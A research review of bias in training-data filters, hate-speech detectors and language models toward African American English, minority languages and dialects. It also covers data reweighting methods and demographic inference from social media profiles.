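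In C4, fewer than a third of the texts that scored above 0.8 had any AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the experiment mostly measured how filters treat keyword lists and other misclassified pages, which builders have good reason to remove. The AAE texts were also shorter, averaging 510 words against 785, and Lucy and colleagues found that most filters give shorter pages lower scores. The 13-of-16 result is therefore weaker evidence of bias against AAE than it appears.

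A second experiment used more reliable examples of AAE, including transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other material, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. The experiment had no matching set of White speakers' conversations or tweets, so it could not test for a gap between the two varieties. The best direct evidence of such a gap remains Blodgett and O'Connor's comparison of language identifiers on tweets of similar length.

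### Text about a group and text by its members

Other audits count sentences that mention a group. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters on 102,727 English documents from a Common Crawl sample. The filters were the C4 blocklist, a separate list of slurs, and two classifiers that detect toxic or abusive text. They also tested three guardrails, models that screen a trained chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful material.

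The C4 blocklist flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. It flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined.

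These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not all text, and this can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the blocklist flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The other filters flag 10 other sentences about the first group but only 3 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 50% for the first group (10 of 20) and 77% for the second (10 of 13), even though it flags both groups equally often.

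The guardrails' rates have a similar problem. Guardrails agreed with the C4 blocklist more than with the other three filters, so a group whose sentences entered the comparison mostly because of the blocklist will tend to have a high guardrail rate too. This may partly explain the extreme figure for Central America, since the blocklist flagged 99.3% of that region's sentences.

Stranisci and Hardmeier avoided this selection in an earlier study. They searched five other Common Crawl samples for people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and ran filters on all the text that named those people. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the filters removed. Its "postcolonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in the West such as African Americans.

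| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The blocklist removed sentences naming women nearly twice as often as those naming men, so this gap exists in unselected text. But the quality filters removed many more sentences, and they removed those naming men more often. Women were 21.5% of the people named before filtering, so most of the shortage of women was already in the crawl. By a rough calculation from the table, they would be 21.2% after the blocklist and 24.7% after the filter based on Reddit links. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the blocklist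 and toxicity classifiers but not of the quality filters.

The study gives no similar figures for transgender people. Dodge and colleagues did measure mentions of sexual orientation in unselected C4 pages and found that the blocklist was more likely to remove these mentions than mentions of race or ethnicity.

Like the audits of hate speech targets, these counts do not show who wrote the text. They also miss people who write in AAE without mentioning race, for example in a post about basketball. A developer who wants a model to understand AAE speakers needs text written by them, while the number and content of sentences about Black Americans matter more for how the model describes Black Americans.

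### Languages with little text

Language identification sometimes rejects text that belongs in an English corpus, but for minority languages a more visible problem is that it accepts text in other languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in a small language. A language identifier recognises 95% of those pages and mislabels only one in 10,000 of the others as being in that language. The resulting corpus has 9,500 correct pages and about 100,000 wrong ones, so more than nine-tenths of it is in other languages. An identifier with the same error rate would produce an almost clean English corpus.

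In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 language-specific collections of text from five large multilingual datasets. For each collection, a volunteer read up to 100 randomly chosen lines and marked whether each was real text in the right language. In datasets of translations, the volunteers also checked whether the paired sentences matched. In 15 collections, none of the sampled lines were correct.

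Errors were concentrated in the smaller languages. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, 93% of lines were correct when each language counted in proportion to its size, but only 72% when every language counted equally. The first figure obscures the problem, as a model's overall accuracy can. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately checked the smallest languages in each dataset, so neither figure describes a typical language. They also asked volunteers to be lenient, so the results are more likely to overstate quality than understate it.

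Five years later, *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) found similar problems in newer corpora of Lombard, a group of related language varieties with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and Switzerland. A native speaker of an Eastern variety checked 100 examples from each corpus. The first four corpora in the table contain automatically gathered text, and human translators produced the fifth.

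| Corpus | Claimed size | Usable (%) | Boilerplate (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Lombard–English) | 8,725,803 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12 | 1 | 87 |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| OLDI Seed (Lombard–English) | 6,193 | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The NLLB sample suggests that about 87,000 of the dataset's 8.7 million pairs are usable, but this estimate is based on a single good example and could easily be several times too high or too low. Much of the mislabelled text in HPLT 3.0 was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. These are also minority languages, so one labelling error can add wrong text to one minority language's corpus and remove real text from another's.

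Signoroni and Rychlý also used spelling to estimate which varieties of Lombard the corpora contained. Western spellings dominated in every corpus except CulturaX, where 98% of the text had Eastern spelling. Nearly all of that text, however, was bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and transport stations. Counting by variety alone would have made Eastern Lombard look well represented in CulturaX, even though the corpus had almost no ordinary Eastern writing.

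### The case for filtering

Signoroni and Rychlý argue that a Lombard corpus like HPLT's is practically unusable without a way to separate good text from bad. English crawls also need filtering because they include repeated privacy policies, computer code, pornography and hate speech, as Gururangan and colleagues note. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite research which found that toxicity filtering reduces the amount of unsafe text models produce but also lowers their benchmark scores somewhat.

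Some of the removed text would also harm the groups it mentions. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were free of offensive or sexual content, as were 36% of those mentioning "gay". Restoring all such pages would give a model some ordinary discussion of same-sex marriage and a larger amount of pornography and abuse. In *Data Caricatures*, the AAE speakers judged texts that the blocklist removed to be inappropriate or stereotyped more often than those it kept. This is weak evidence because the speakers hardly agreed with one another about which texts were inappropriate or stereotyped.

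Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters had flagged. But the sample deliberately included extra cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the percentage for all flagged text could be quite different. Two students also cannot represent the range of people the sentences describe.

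Leaving text out of training data does not always harm the people who wrote it. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people do not want companies to train models on their work, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American English text without the speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk.

These arguments support removing harmful text, but not removing a whole page because of one word. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the C4 blocklist to single sentences, it removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences naming people, depending on the group. Applied to whole pages, the blocklist removed 21% of the text that had passed C4's other rules. The figures come from different samples, but they suggest that most of the text lost to the blocklist was in sentences that contained no listed word. Deleting only the sentences with a listed word would keep much of that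 text, but it would leave gaps in the pages and still remove sentences in which speakers use a reclaimed slur among themselves.

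## Tests of how models perform for different groups

Missing text matters to a model's users only if it changes what the model does for them. Researchers test this by giving a model text from different groups and comparing its accuracy or judgements. Scarce training text can cause a gap in the results, but there are other possible causes. People may have labelled one group's text badly, the task may be harder for one group, or a later stage of training may have changed the model's behaviour. Most studies measure a gap without separating these causes. A few change only the training text and measure again, which gives much better evidence of whether the text caused the gap.

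### Age and toxicity

Hovy and Søgaard published one of the first such tests in 2015. They took programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, called taggers, which had been trained on newspapers, and ran them on English and German text by people of known age. The taggers did better on older people's writing, and differences in vocabulary did not fully explain the gap. Developers at the time built other language software on top of taggers, so tagging mistakes that do little harm by themselves could cause errors in that software.

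In 2019, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* found that detectors trained on five sets of tweets flagged African American English (AAE) as abusive more often than other English. Sap and colleagues reported the same year that detectors were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. A platform that relied on such a detector would remove harmless posts more often when they were written in AAE.

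These detectors learn from tweets that people have labelled, so Sap and colleagues also tested the labelling. Annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive when told that they were probably in AAE. Collecting more AAE tweets would not fix this, because annotators who misread the dialect would mislabel the new tweets too.

The AAE tweets in these comparisons might also have contained more insults. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a later study by Halevy and colleagues that compared AAE with standard English of the same meaning. Detectors still rated the AAE as more toxic, and standard methods for removing bias from a model did not close the gap.

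### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Researchers usually test hate-speech detectors on research datasets, which can hide failures on ordinary posts. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead drew random samples from the complete day of tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues recorded in September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets, excluding retweets, for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates Twitter. Three annotators per sample labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neither, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

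On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tonneau and colleagues measured detectors by average precision, which suits such rare events. The detector ranks all the tweets by how hateful they seem. For each truly hateful tweet, precision is the share of hateful tweets among all those ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a sample has two hateful tweets and the detector ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on these samples.

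The table gives the score of the best detector for each language and country, and the same detector's score on existing research datasets. Perspective, a widely used commercial tool, was the best detector for every language and country except German and Nigeria, where a freely available model did better.

| Sample | Ordinary day (%) | Research datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7 | 40.1 |
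| Spanish | 34.1 | 50.9 |
| German | 19.3 | 64.3 |
| Portuguese | 14.5 | 30.9 |
| Indonesian | 11.1 | 65.5 |
| Arabic | 10.2 | 18.7 |
| English | 10.1 | 58.9 |
| Turkish | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| India | 42.9 | 61.9 |
| Nigeria | 30.9 | 65.7 |
| United States | 12.3 | 58.9 |
| Kenya | 9.1 | 31.6 |

Across all the detectors, including two general language models not specially trained for the task, the average was 9.4% on the ordinary day, 40% on research datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to probe known weaknesses. On the ordinary day, the average was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three.

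Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% reflects differences in how common hateful tweets are. Suppose a detector flags 60% of hateful tweets and 1% of all others. In a research dataset where 30% of the tweets are hateful, 96% of the tweets it flags will be hateful. That figure drops to 51% at India's rate of hate speech, 23% at the American rate and 11% at the Kenyan rate, even though the detector is equally good at recognising hate in every case. The low scores are a fair warning to anyone moderating real posts, but they exaggerate how much worse the detectors are at recognising hate in those posts, and India's lead over Kenya may have little to do with language. The Kenyan score is also based on only 31 hateful tweets.

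Nigeria is a better test because two detectors were tested on the same tweets. The one trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, and Perspective scored 8.6%. This suggests that training on text from the right country helps a lot. Some of the advantage may come from the labels, though, because Tonneau and colleagues based their instructions to annotators partly on the definition of hate speech used for the Nigerian detector.

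The amount of labelled text did not predict a detector's score. English has the most labelled text, but its score was second to last among the languages. Across the twelve samples, the correlation was −0.47, which could be chance. Scores were higher when the groups covered by research datasets more closely matched the groups attacked that day (a correlation of 0.76). Political hatred, for instance, was common in American tweets but scarce in the datasets, and detectors often missed it. The match is only a plausible explanation for the scores, because there were just twelve samples and some overlapped. India had both a close match and a high rate of hate speech, and either could have raised its score.

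These failures hurt the targets of hate speech most. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets ranked highest by the best detector, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. Reviewing the top 10% would find 70% to 90% in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. In English, that would mean reviewing 5.1 million tweets a day. Deleting posts automatically would harm other people, because about a third of the 50 highest-ranked tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

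### Depression in Facebook posts

Researchers cannot easily hold other factors equal when they compare languages. Sunny Rai's team came closer in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* by comparing Black and White English speakers in the United States. Half of the 868 participants were Black and half were White, and the two groups had similar ages and the same mix of men and women. The participants shared their Facebook posts and answered a standard questionnaire on depression severity.

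White participants used "I", "me" and "my" more often the more depressed they were. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with depression. Five groups of words for negative feelings, such as worthlessness and not belonging, showed the same pattern. The pronoun result strengthens the weaker evidence from Aguirre and colleagues' audit.

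Rai's team then trained one model on posts by White participants and another on a similar amount of text by Black participants. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the severity participants reported.

| Trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

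Measured by the squared correlation, the model trained on White participants accounted for about 15% of the variation in severity among White people and under 2% among Black people. The model trained on Black participants did no better for Black people, which suggests that a shortage of writing by Black people is not the whole problem. Another method, which used numerical representations from a language model, gave the same pattern with lower correlations.

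The sample of Black participants may have been too small to learn from, although the same number of White participants was enough. Perhaps the measured features of Facebook posts carry little information about depression in Black Americans, which would make it harder to detect in that group whatever the training data. Signs that the study did not measure, such as tone of voice, might work better. According to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, researchers and public health officials have been testing programs that could spot a rise in depression across a population. Such a program could miss a rise among Black people.

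### What models infer from a dialect

A model can also understand a text and still judge its writer unfairly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, borrowed a method from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker in two dialects and rate each "guise". They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in AAE and in standard American English. One AAE tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompt never mentioned race. It asked the model to complete a sentence about the kind of person who says such a thing, and for each adjective the researchers compared

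log(probability after the AAE text) − log(probability after the standard text)

A positive result means the model associates the adjective with AAE. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the AAE text and 0.001 after the standard text, the result would be 0.69. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs with matching meanings. They added a set of unmatched tweets because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things.

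The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English (AAE) included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". They were more negative on average than the adjectives Americans chose to describe African Americans in any of a series of studies going back to 1933. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the same models gave much more favourable adjectives, and GPT-4's were all positive.

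The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in hypothetical trials. When the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted AAE speakers in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE speakers and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these percentages do not predict real sentences. The risk is more immediate in hiring, where employers already use software to analyse applicants' social-media posts.

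Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but showed more of this hidden prejudice, so these results do not seem to come from a failure to understand text that is scarce in the training data. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the models learned the prejudice from web text that mocks or disparages AAE, and that developers remove open racism from training data but have no measures to remove this kind. They did not test that explanation by changing the training data.

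Two studies from 2026 extend the finding to newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated AAE more negatively, and the gap grew when both versions were shown together, as might happen when a model ranks job applicants. The gap was also larger when the prompt named the dialect. This seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models answered favourably when prompts openly named a race, but naming a dialect may not have the same effect as naming a race. The models were also rating the tweet itself, and calling a tweet unsophisticated is milder than calling its writer stupid.

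Abdullah and Orji tested whether models react to race or to a dialect's low prestige, since AAE differs from standard American English in both. They put 260 sentences into AAE, standard American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, then placed them in prompts about choosing a tenant, accepting a neighbour and picking a roommate. All ten models associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English fared better than standard American English in the tenant prompts but worse in the more personal ones. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from nationality or race. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, but they may still reflect how a model renders Pidgin more than how Nigerians write it.

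### The same questions in two dialects

Reasoning problems have right answers, so testing models on them avoids arguments about whether a judgement is fair. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other people checked that no necessary information had changed. The table gives the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly when asked directly.

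| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 |

All but one of the models that Lin and colleagues tested did significantly worse in African American English (AAE), but the size of the gap can change with the prompt. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap came from the 240 planning questions, on which its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in AAE. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 66.2% on those questions in AAE, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. It could not have improved this easily if the original gap had come mostly from failing to understand AAE. Much of that gap must have come from how it approached the questions.

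o1-preview, the only one of these models trained to reason at length before it answers, had the smallest gap. Its error rate still rose from 10.8% to 13.4%, so an AAE speaker would have met about a quarter more errors. The tests date from late 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their gaps may be smaller still. However, a model that understands a dialect better does not necessarily treat its speakers better. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which native speakers of ten varieties of English rated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 understood the varieties better, but its replies to speakers of less prestigious varieties were more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's by 18 percentage points.

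*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) lists similar results for varieties other than AAE. In one 2025 study, models were worse at working out which word people were discussing in Indian English conversations than in American English ones. Another found consistently lower scores for five under-represented English dialects across 12 datasets.

### Languages with little text

In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries have few, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. The article concludes that AI models are often too inaccurate to be useful where people most need information. It tested no models, so its evidence shows how much text is available in each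 language, not how good the models' answers are.

People in poor countries use AI much less than people in rich ones. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) found that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT, on average, nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. Language is only one possible reason. Others are the high cost of mobile data and a lack of digital skills.

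Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to isolate the effect of language. After adjusting for social, economic and demographic differences between countries, they found that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower than expected in countries whose main languages have little text. This is consistent with poor answers putting people off, but these countries could also differ in ways the study did not adjust for. If the estimate is right, language explains a small part of a fifty-fold difference in AI use.

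### Experiments that changed the training text

Unlike the tests of general language models above, *VALUE* (2022) changed what the models learned from, though on a small scale. It used rules to add features of AAE to standard benchmark questions while keeping the answers the same. A small language model trained on one version usually did best on test questions in that version, and training on both usually gave the best results overall. Changing only the wording of the training text therefore changed which dialect the model handled better. The gaps were small, however, at 1.2% on one task that used more natural AAE. Lin and colleagues found that adding AAE features by rule lowers scores less than rewriting by AAE speakers does, so *VALUE* may understate the problem.

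A model trained on equal amounts of data from each group can still perform worse for some groups. *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (2023) trained speech recognition software on recordings balanced across the three main dialects of Irish. The software got 37.4% of words wrong for Ulster speakers, 32.5% for Connacht speakers and 30.7% for Munster speakers. Something other than the amount of training data made Ulster speech harder to recognize, perhaps the dialect itself or the particular speakers and recordings in the test.

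*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) took nine language models already trained on French and trained each further on 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Québec French text. The study varied only the mixture of text, keeping the amount and the training method the same. One mixture was formal, from literature, news and Wikipedia, and another was informal, mostly from web forums and social media. The study then tested whether the models could pick the meaning of each of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten options.

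The informal text lowered scores in eight of the nine models, by 4 points on average, although it would be expected to help if dialect speakers are badly served because their everyday writing is missing. Scores averaged 5.3 points higher with the formal text than with the informal text. CroissantLLM gained most, rising from 27.5% to 35.7% with formal text but only to 28.2% with informal text. Doubling the amount of a half-and-half mixture barely changed its score (33.7% to 33.8%). Removing the literature from the full mixture cut the score to 28.3%, while removing the Wikipedia text, which was twice as large, made no difference.

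The experiment shows that text from the right region can be unsuitable for a given purpose, but it does not show that forum posts are useless for learning a dialect. Khan and colleagues suggest that the test favours traditional expressions, which old novels contain and present-day posts may not. A test of current slang could easily have produced the opposite result. Two-thirds of the informal mixture also came from a single forum, so its users' writing habits may have influenced the results more than Québec usage in general.

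It also found declines that an average would hide. CroissantLLM's score on a small test of reading comprehension in standard French fell from 56.2% to 37.7% after the formal training. The two models that initially did best on Québec expressions got slightly worse. Khan and colleagues used a method that makes only small changes to a model, so larger models might benefit from more intensive training.

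In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) further trained three models on about 20 million tokens covering 18 national and regional varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican. The table shows the models' scores on GLUE, a set of standard English tasks, and on the AAE version of those tasks from *VALUE*.

| Model | GLUE, before → after | AAE version, before → after | Gap, before → after |
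|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 59.1 | 56.1 → 50.3 | 12.3 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 46.6 | 43.2 → 38.8 | 9.7 → 7.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.6 | 52.8 → 42.3 | 10.0 → 8.3 |

The gap between the dialects narrowed in all three models, but only because scores fell further in standard English than in AAE, so AAE speakers would have received worse service than before. The new text was not chosen for AAE, and results were mixed on tests that included Indian and Australian English. Sarcasm detection scores rose from 37.5 to 42.8 in Qwen but fell from 34.4 to 12.5 in Gemma. Painter and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of additional standard English, so the losses may have come from further training of any kind.

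### The effect of later training

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *DiaLLM*, instruction training changed Qwen's gap between AAE and standard English more than the new dialect text did. Qwen's score on the AAE tasks rose from 50.3 to 65.6, slightly above its score in standard English. Llama's gap also shrank, but by less. The instructions given to both models were general and contained no dialect. A gap in a finished model therefore doesn't reliably show what its pretraining corpus lacked.

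Later training can also favour one dialect. Developers often steer the main model with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts and tended to score text higher when it was closer to White Americans' standard English. A model trained with such rewards could move away from AAE even if its original training text contained plenty of it.

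Later training seems to have had little effect on models' hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5's explicit statements about African Americans were far more favourable, but the adjectives it linked to AAE were not significantly different. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama directly to give the AAE and standard versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it compared two.

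### Scale and transfer between languages

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) argues against relying on much larger models to fix uneven performance across groups without balancing the data. Scaling laws are formulas for predicting how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, as measured by a single score. A larger dataset includes more communities, which may want different things from a model, so the score can rise while the model gets worse for some of them. The paper compares this with the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model's limited capacity is split among many languages and performance tends to drop most for those with the least text. It bases its argument on earlier research and does not test it with an experiment.

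Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the curse directly in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They fitted the formula

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. The other letters are constants. The positive exponent on the first K means that extra languages use up capacity. The negative exponent on the second K means that each language needs slightly less text, because the model also learns from text in the others. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language.

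The harm from adding languages to a model is therefore real but mild, and a developer can avoid it by spending more. Languages with little text gain most from sharing a model. In a comparison of eight languages, further training of a multilingual model gave better results than training a new model on one language until the new model had seen between 144 and 283 billion tokens. Few languages have close to that much text. This is strong evidence that adding data in other languages need not leave languages with little text worse off.

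However, the benefit depends on which languages are combined. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages and measured how much text each needed to reach a given loss. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. Languages with different scripts interfered with each other more, and Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The formula also assumes that each language supplies an equal amount of text, but the amounts on the web are very unequal.

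Diaz and Madaio's objection to relying on one score still holds despite these results, because *ATLAS* measured only loss, which can be misleading. When Khan and colleagues removed literature from the Québec mixture, CroissantLLM became much better at predicting held-out Québec text, probably because the literary passages were the hardest to predict, but much worse at understanding Québec expressions. The larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested predicted AAE more accurately but produced harsher judgments of its speakers. *ATLAS* also treats each language as uniform, so developers cannot use it to determine whether a larger model that improves in English improves equally for speakers of AAE or Nigerian Pidgin.

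## Reweighting and resampling the data already collected

The cheapest remedies for a skewed dataset require no new text. Researchers change how much each writer counts so that groups match their shares of the target population. They can remove data from writers in overrepresented groups, duplicate data from writers in underrepresented ones, or assign each writer a weight.

### Discarding, copying and weighting

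Suppose 80% of the 1,000 users in a sample are under 50, compared with 55% of the population. If 30% of the younger users and 10% of the older ones use a certain word, the unweighted estimate is that 26% of people use it.

Downsampling means discarding users at random from the over-represented group. To make the 200 older users 45% of the sample, a researcher would keep 244 of the 800 younger users and discard the other 556. The remaining 444 users have the right age mix, but the researcher has lost more than half of the original sample.

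Oversampling means keeping everyone and copying members of the smaller group. Older users would each need to appear about 3.3 times on average. The copies add no information, because the text still comes from only 200 people, and a model trained repeatedly on the same text may memorise it.

Post-stratification gives each person a weight instead:

weight = population share ÷ sample share

Each younger user gets a weight of 0.55 ÷ 0.80 = 0.6875, and each older user gets 0.45 ÷ 0.20 = 2.25. The estimate becomes 0.55 × 30% + 0.45 × 10%, or 21%.

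Weighting costs some precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.6875² + 200 × 2.25²) ≈ 719

The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 719 people. That is still better than the 444 left after downsampling.

Developers use the same methods on training data, and builders of multilingual models often oversample the smaller languages. Balancing the groups can lower a model's overall accuracy. Golder (2022), in *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, reviewed 67 studies and found two that had trained race classifiers on balanced data. One discarded users from the largest group, and its classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 41%. The other copied users from the smaller groups, and accuracy fell from 84%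 to 68%. The classifiers no longer favoured the largest group, which counts most in an overall score. Equalising the groups in Aguirre and colleagues' depression data had a similar effect.

### Several attributes at once

To post-stratify by age and gender together, a researcher needs the population share of every combination, such as women under 50. Official statistics often give only the shares for age and for gender separately. One shortcut is to multiply these shares. If 55% of the population are under 50 and 50% are women, this gives an estimate of 27.5% for women under 50. The estimate is wrong if women make up more of the older group, for example because they live longer.

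Raking avoids that assumption about the sample by adjusting one attribute at a time. Suppose the 1,000 users are 500 younger men, 300 younger women, 100 older men and 100 older women. Applying the age weights gives the right age mix but leaves women at 43% of the total. Scaling women up and men down brings women to 50% but lowers the share under 50 from 55% to 54.1%. The program therefore adjusts age again, then gender, and continues until both are close enough to their targets.

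### Guessing who the writers are

All of these methods require knowing each group's share of the sample. Researchers usually obtain it through demographic inference, which means estimating attributes such as age or race from a name, picture, profile or text.

*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) introduces M3, a program that estimates a Twitter user's gender, which of four age groups they belong to, and whether the account belongs to an organisation. M3 works in 32 languages and uses the account's username, screen name, short biography and profile picture. It ignores tweets, partly because a researcher may have only one from each user, and partly because guessing demographics from someone's tweets could bias a later analysis of the same tweets.

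Most of the labelled profiles were in English. To cover other languages, Wang and colleagues first trained a classifier on pictures, which vary less between languages than words do. When it made a high-confidence prediction for an unlabelled profile, they used that prediction as a label to train the text classifier on the person's biography. They also translated biographies word by word with bilingual dictionaries.

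On 4,732 profiles labelled by crowd workers, M3 had an F1 score of 0.92 for gender and 0.90 for organisations, but only 0.43 for age, compared with 0.21 for random guessing. Without the two techniques for reaching other languages, the scores were 0.88, 0.66 and 0.33. Age scores ranged from 0.28 in Bosnian to 0.73 in Slovenian and Welsh. People also find age hard to judge from a profile, and the crowd workers agreed on it much less often than on gender.

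M3's gender errors were also uneven. On a set of face photographs, it labelled 14% of darker-skinned women as men, while its error rate was 1% or less for lighter-skinned women and for men of either skin tone. Wang and colleagues describe darker-skinned men as the group with the lowest accuracy. However, the low figure for men in their results is the share of people *labelled* as men who were men, and it is low because some women were labelled as men.

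### Estimating who is on the platform

Wang and colleagues used M3's predictions to estimate inclusion probabilities, the chances that people of a given age and gender are on Twitter. If 5% of younger people in a country use Twitter and 1% of older people do, a district with 100 younger and 20 older users should have about 100 ÷ 0.05 + 20 ÷ 0.01 = 4,000 residents. Their models start from the known populations of many districts and find the probabilities that best reproduce them.

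They applied this to 3.2 million users in 30 European countries. When they predicted the population of a region left out of the training data, the average error was 88% with only the number of Twitter users, about 60% with either age or gender added, and 54% with both. A model that also used the census count for each combination of age and gender had an error of 33%, although part of that gain may come from its use of logarithms. Its average error was 81% when the training data included no regions from the same country, so the probabilities from one country do not work well in another.

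These results show that inferred age and gender contain information about who uses Twitter. But the test measured only population counts, so it does not establish that weighting gives better estimates of what people think or how they write.

### Inference with language models

General language models can now infer demographics without special training. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 increasing amounts of information about 263 American X users. The table gives the percentage of users each model classified correctly, with results for the older GPT-4o in the last row.

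| Information given | Age (six groups) | Gender | Race or ethnicity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35 | 94 | 69 | 23 |
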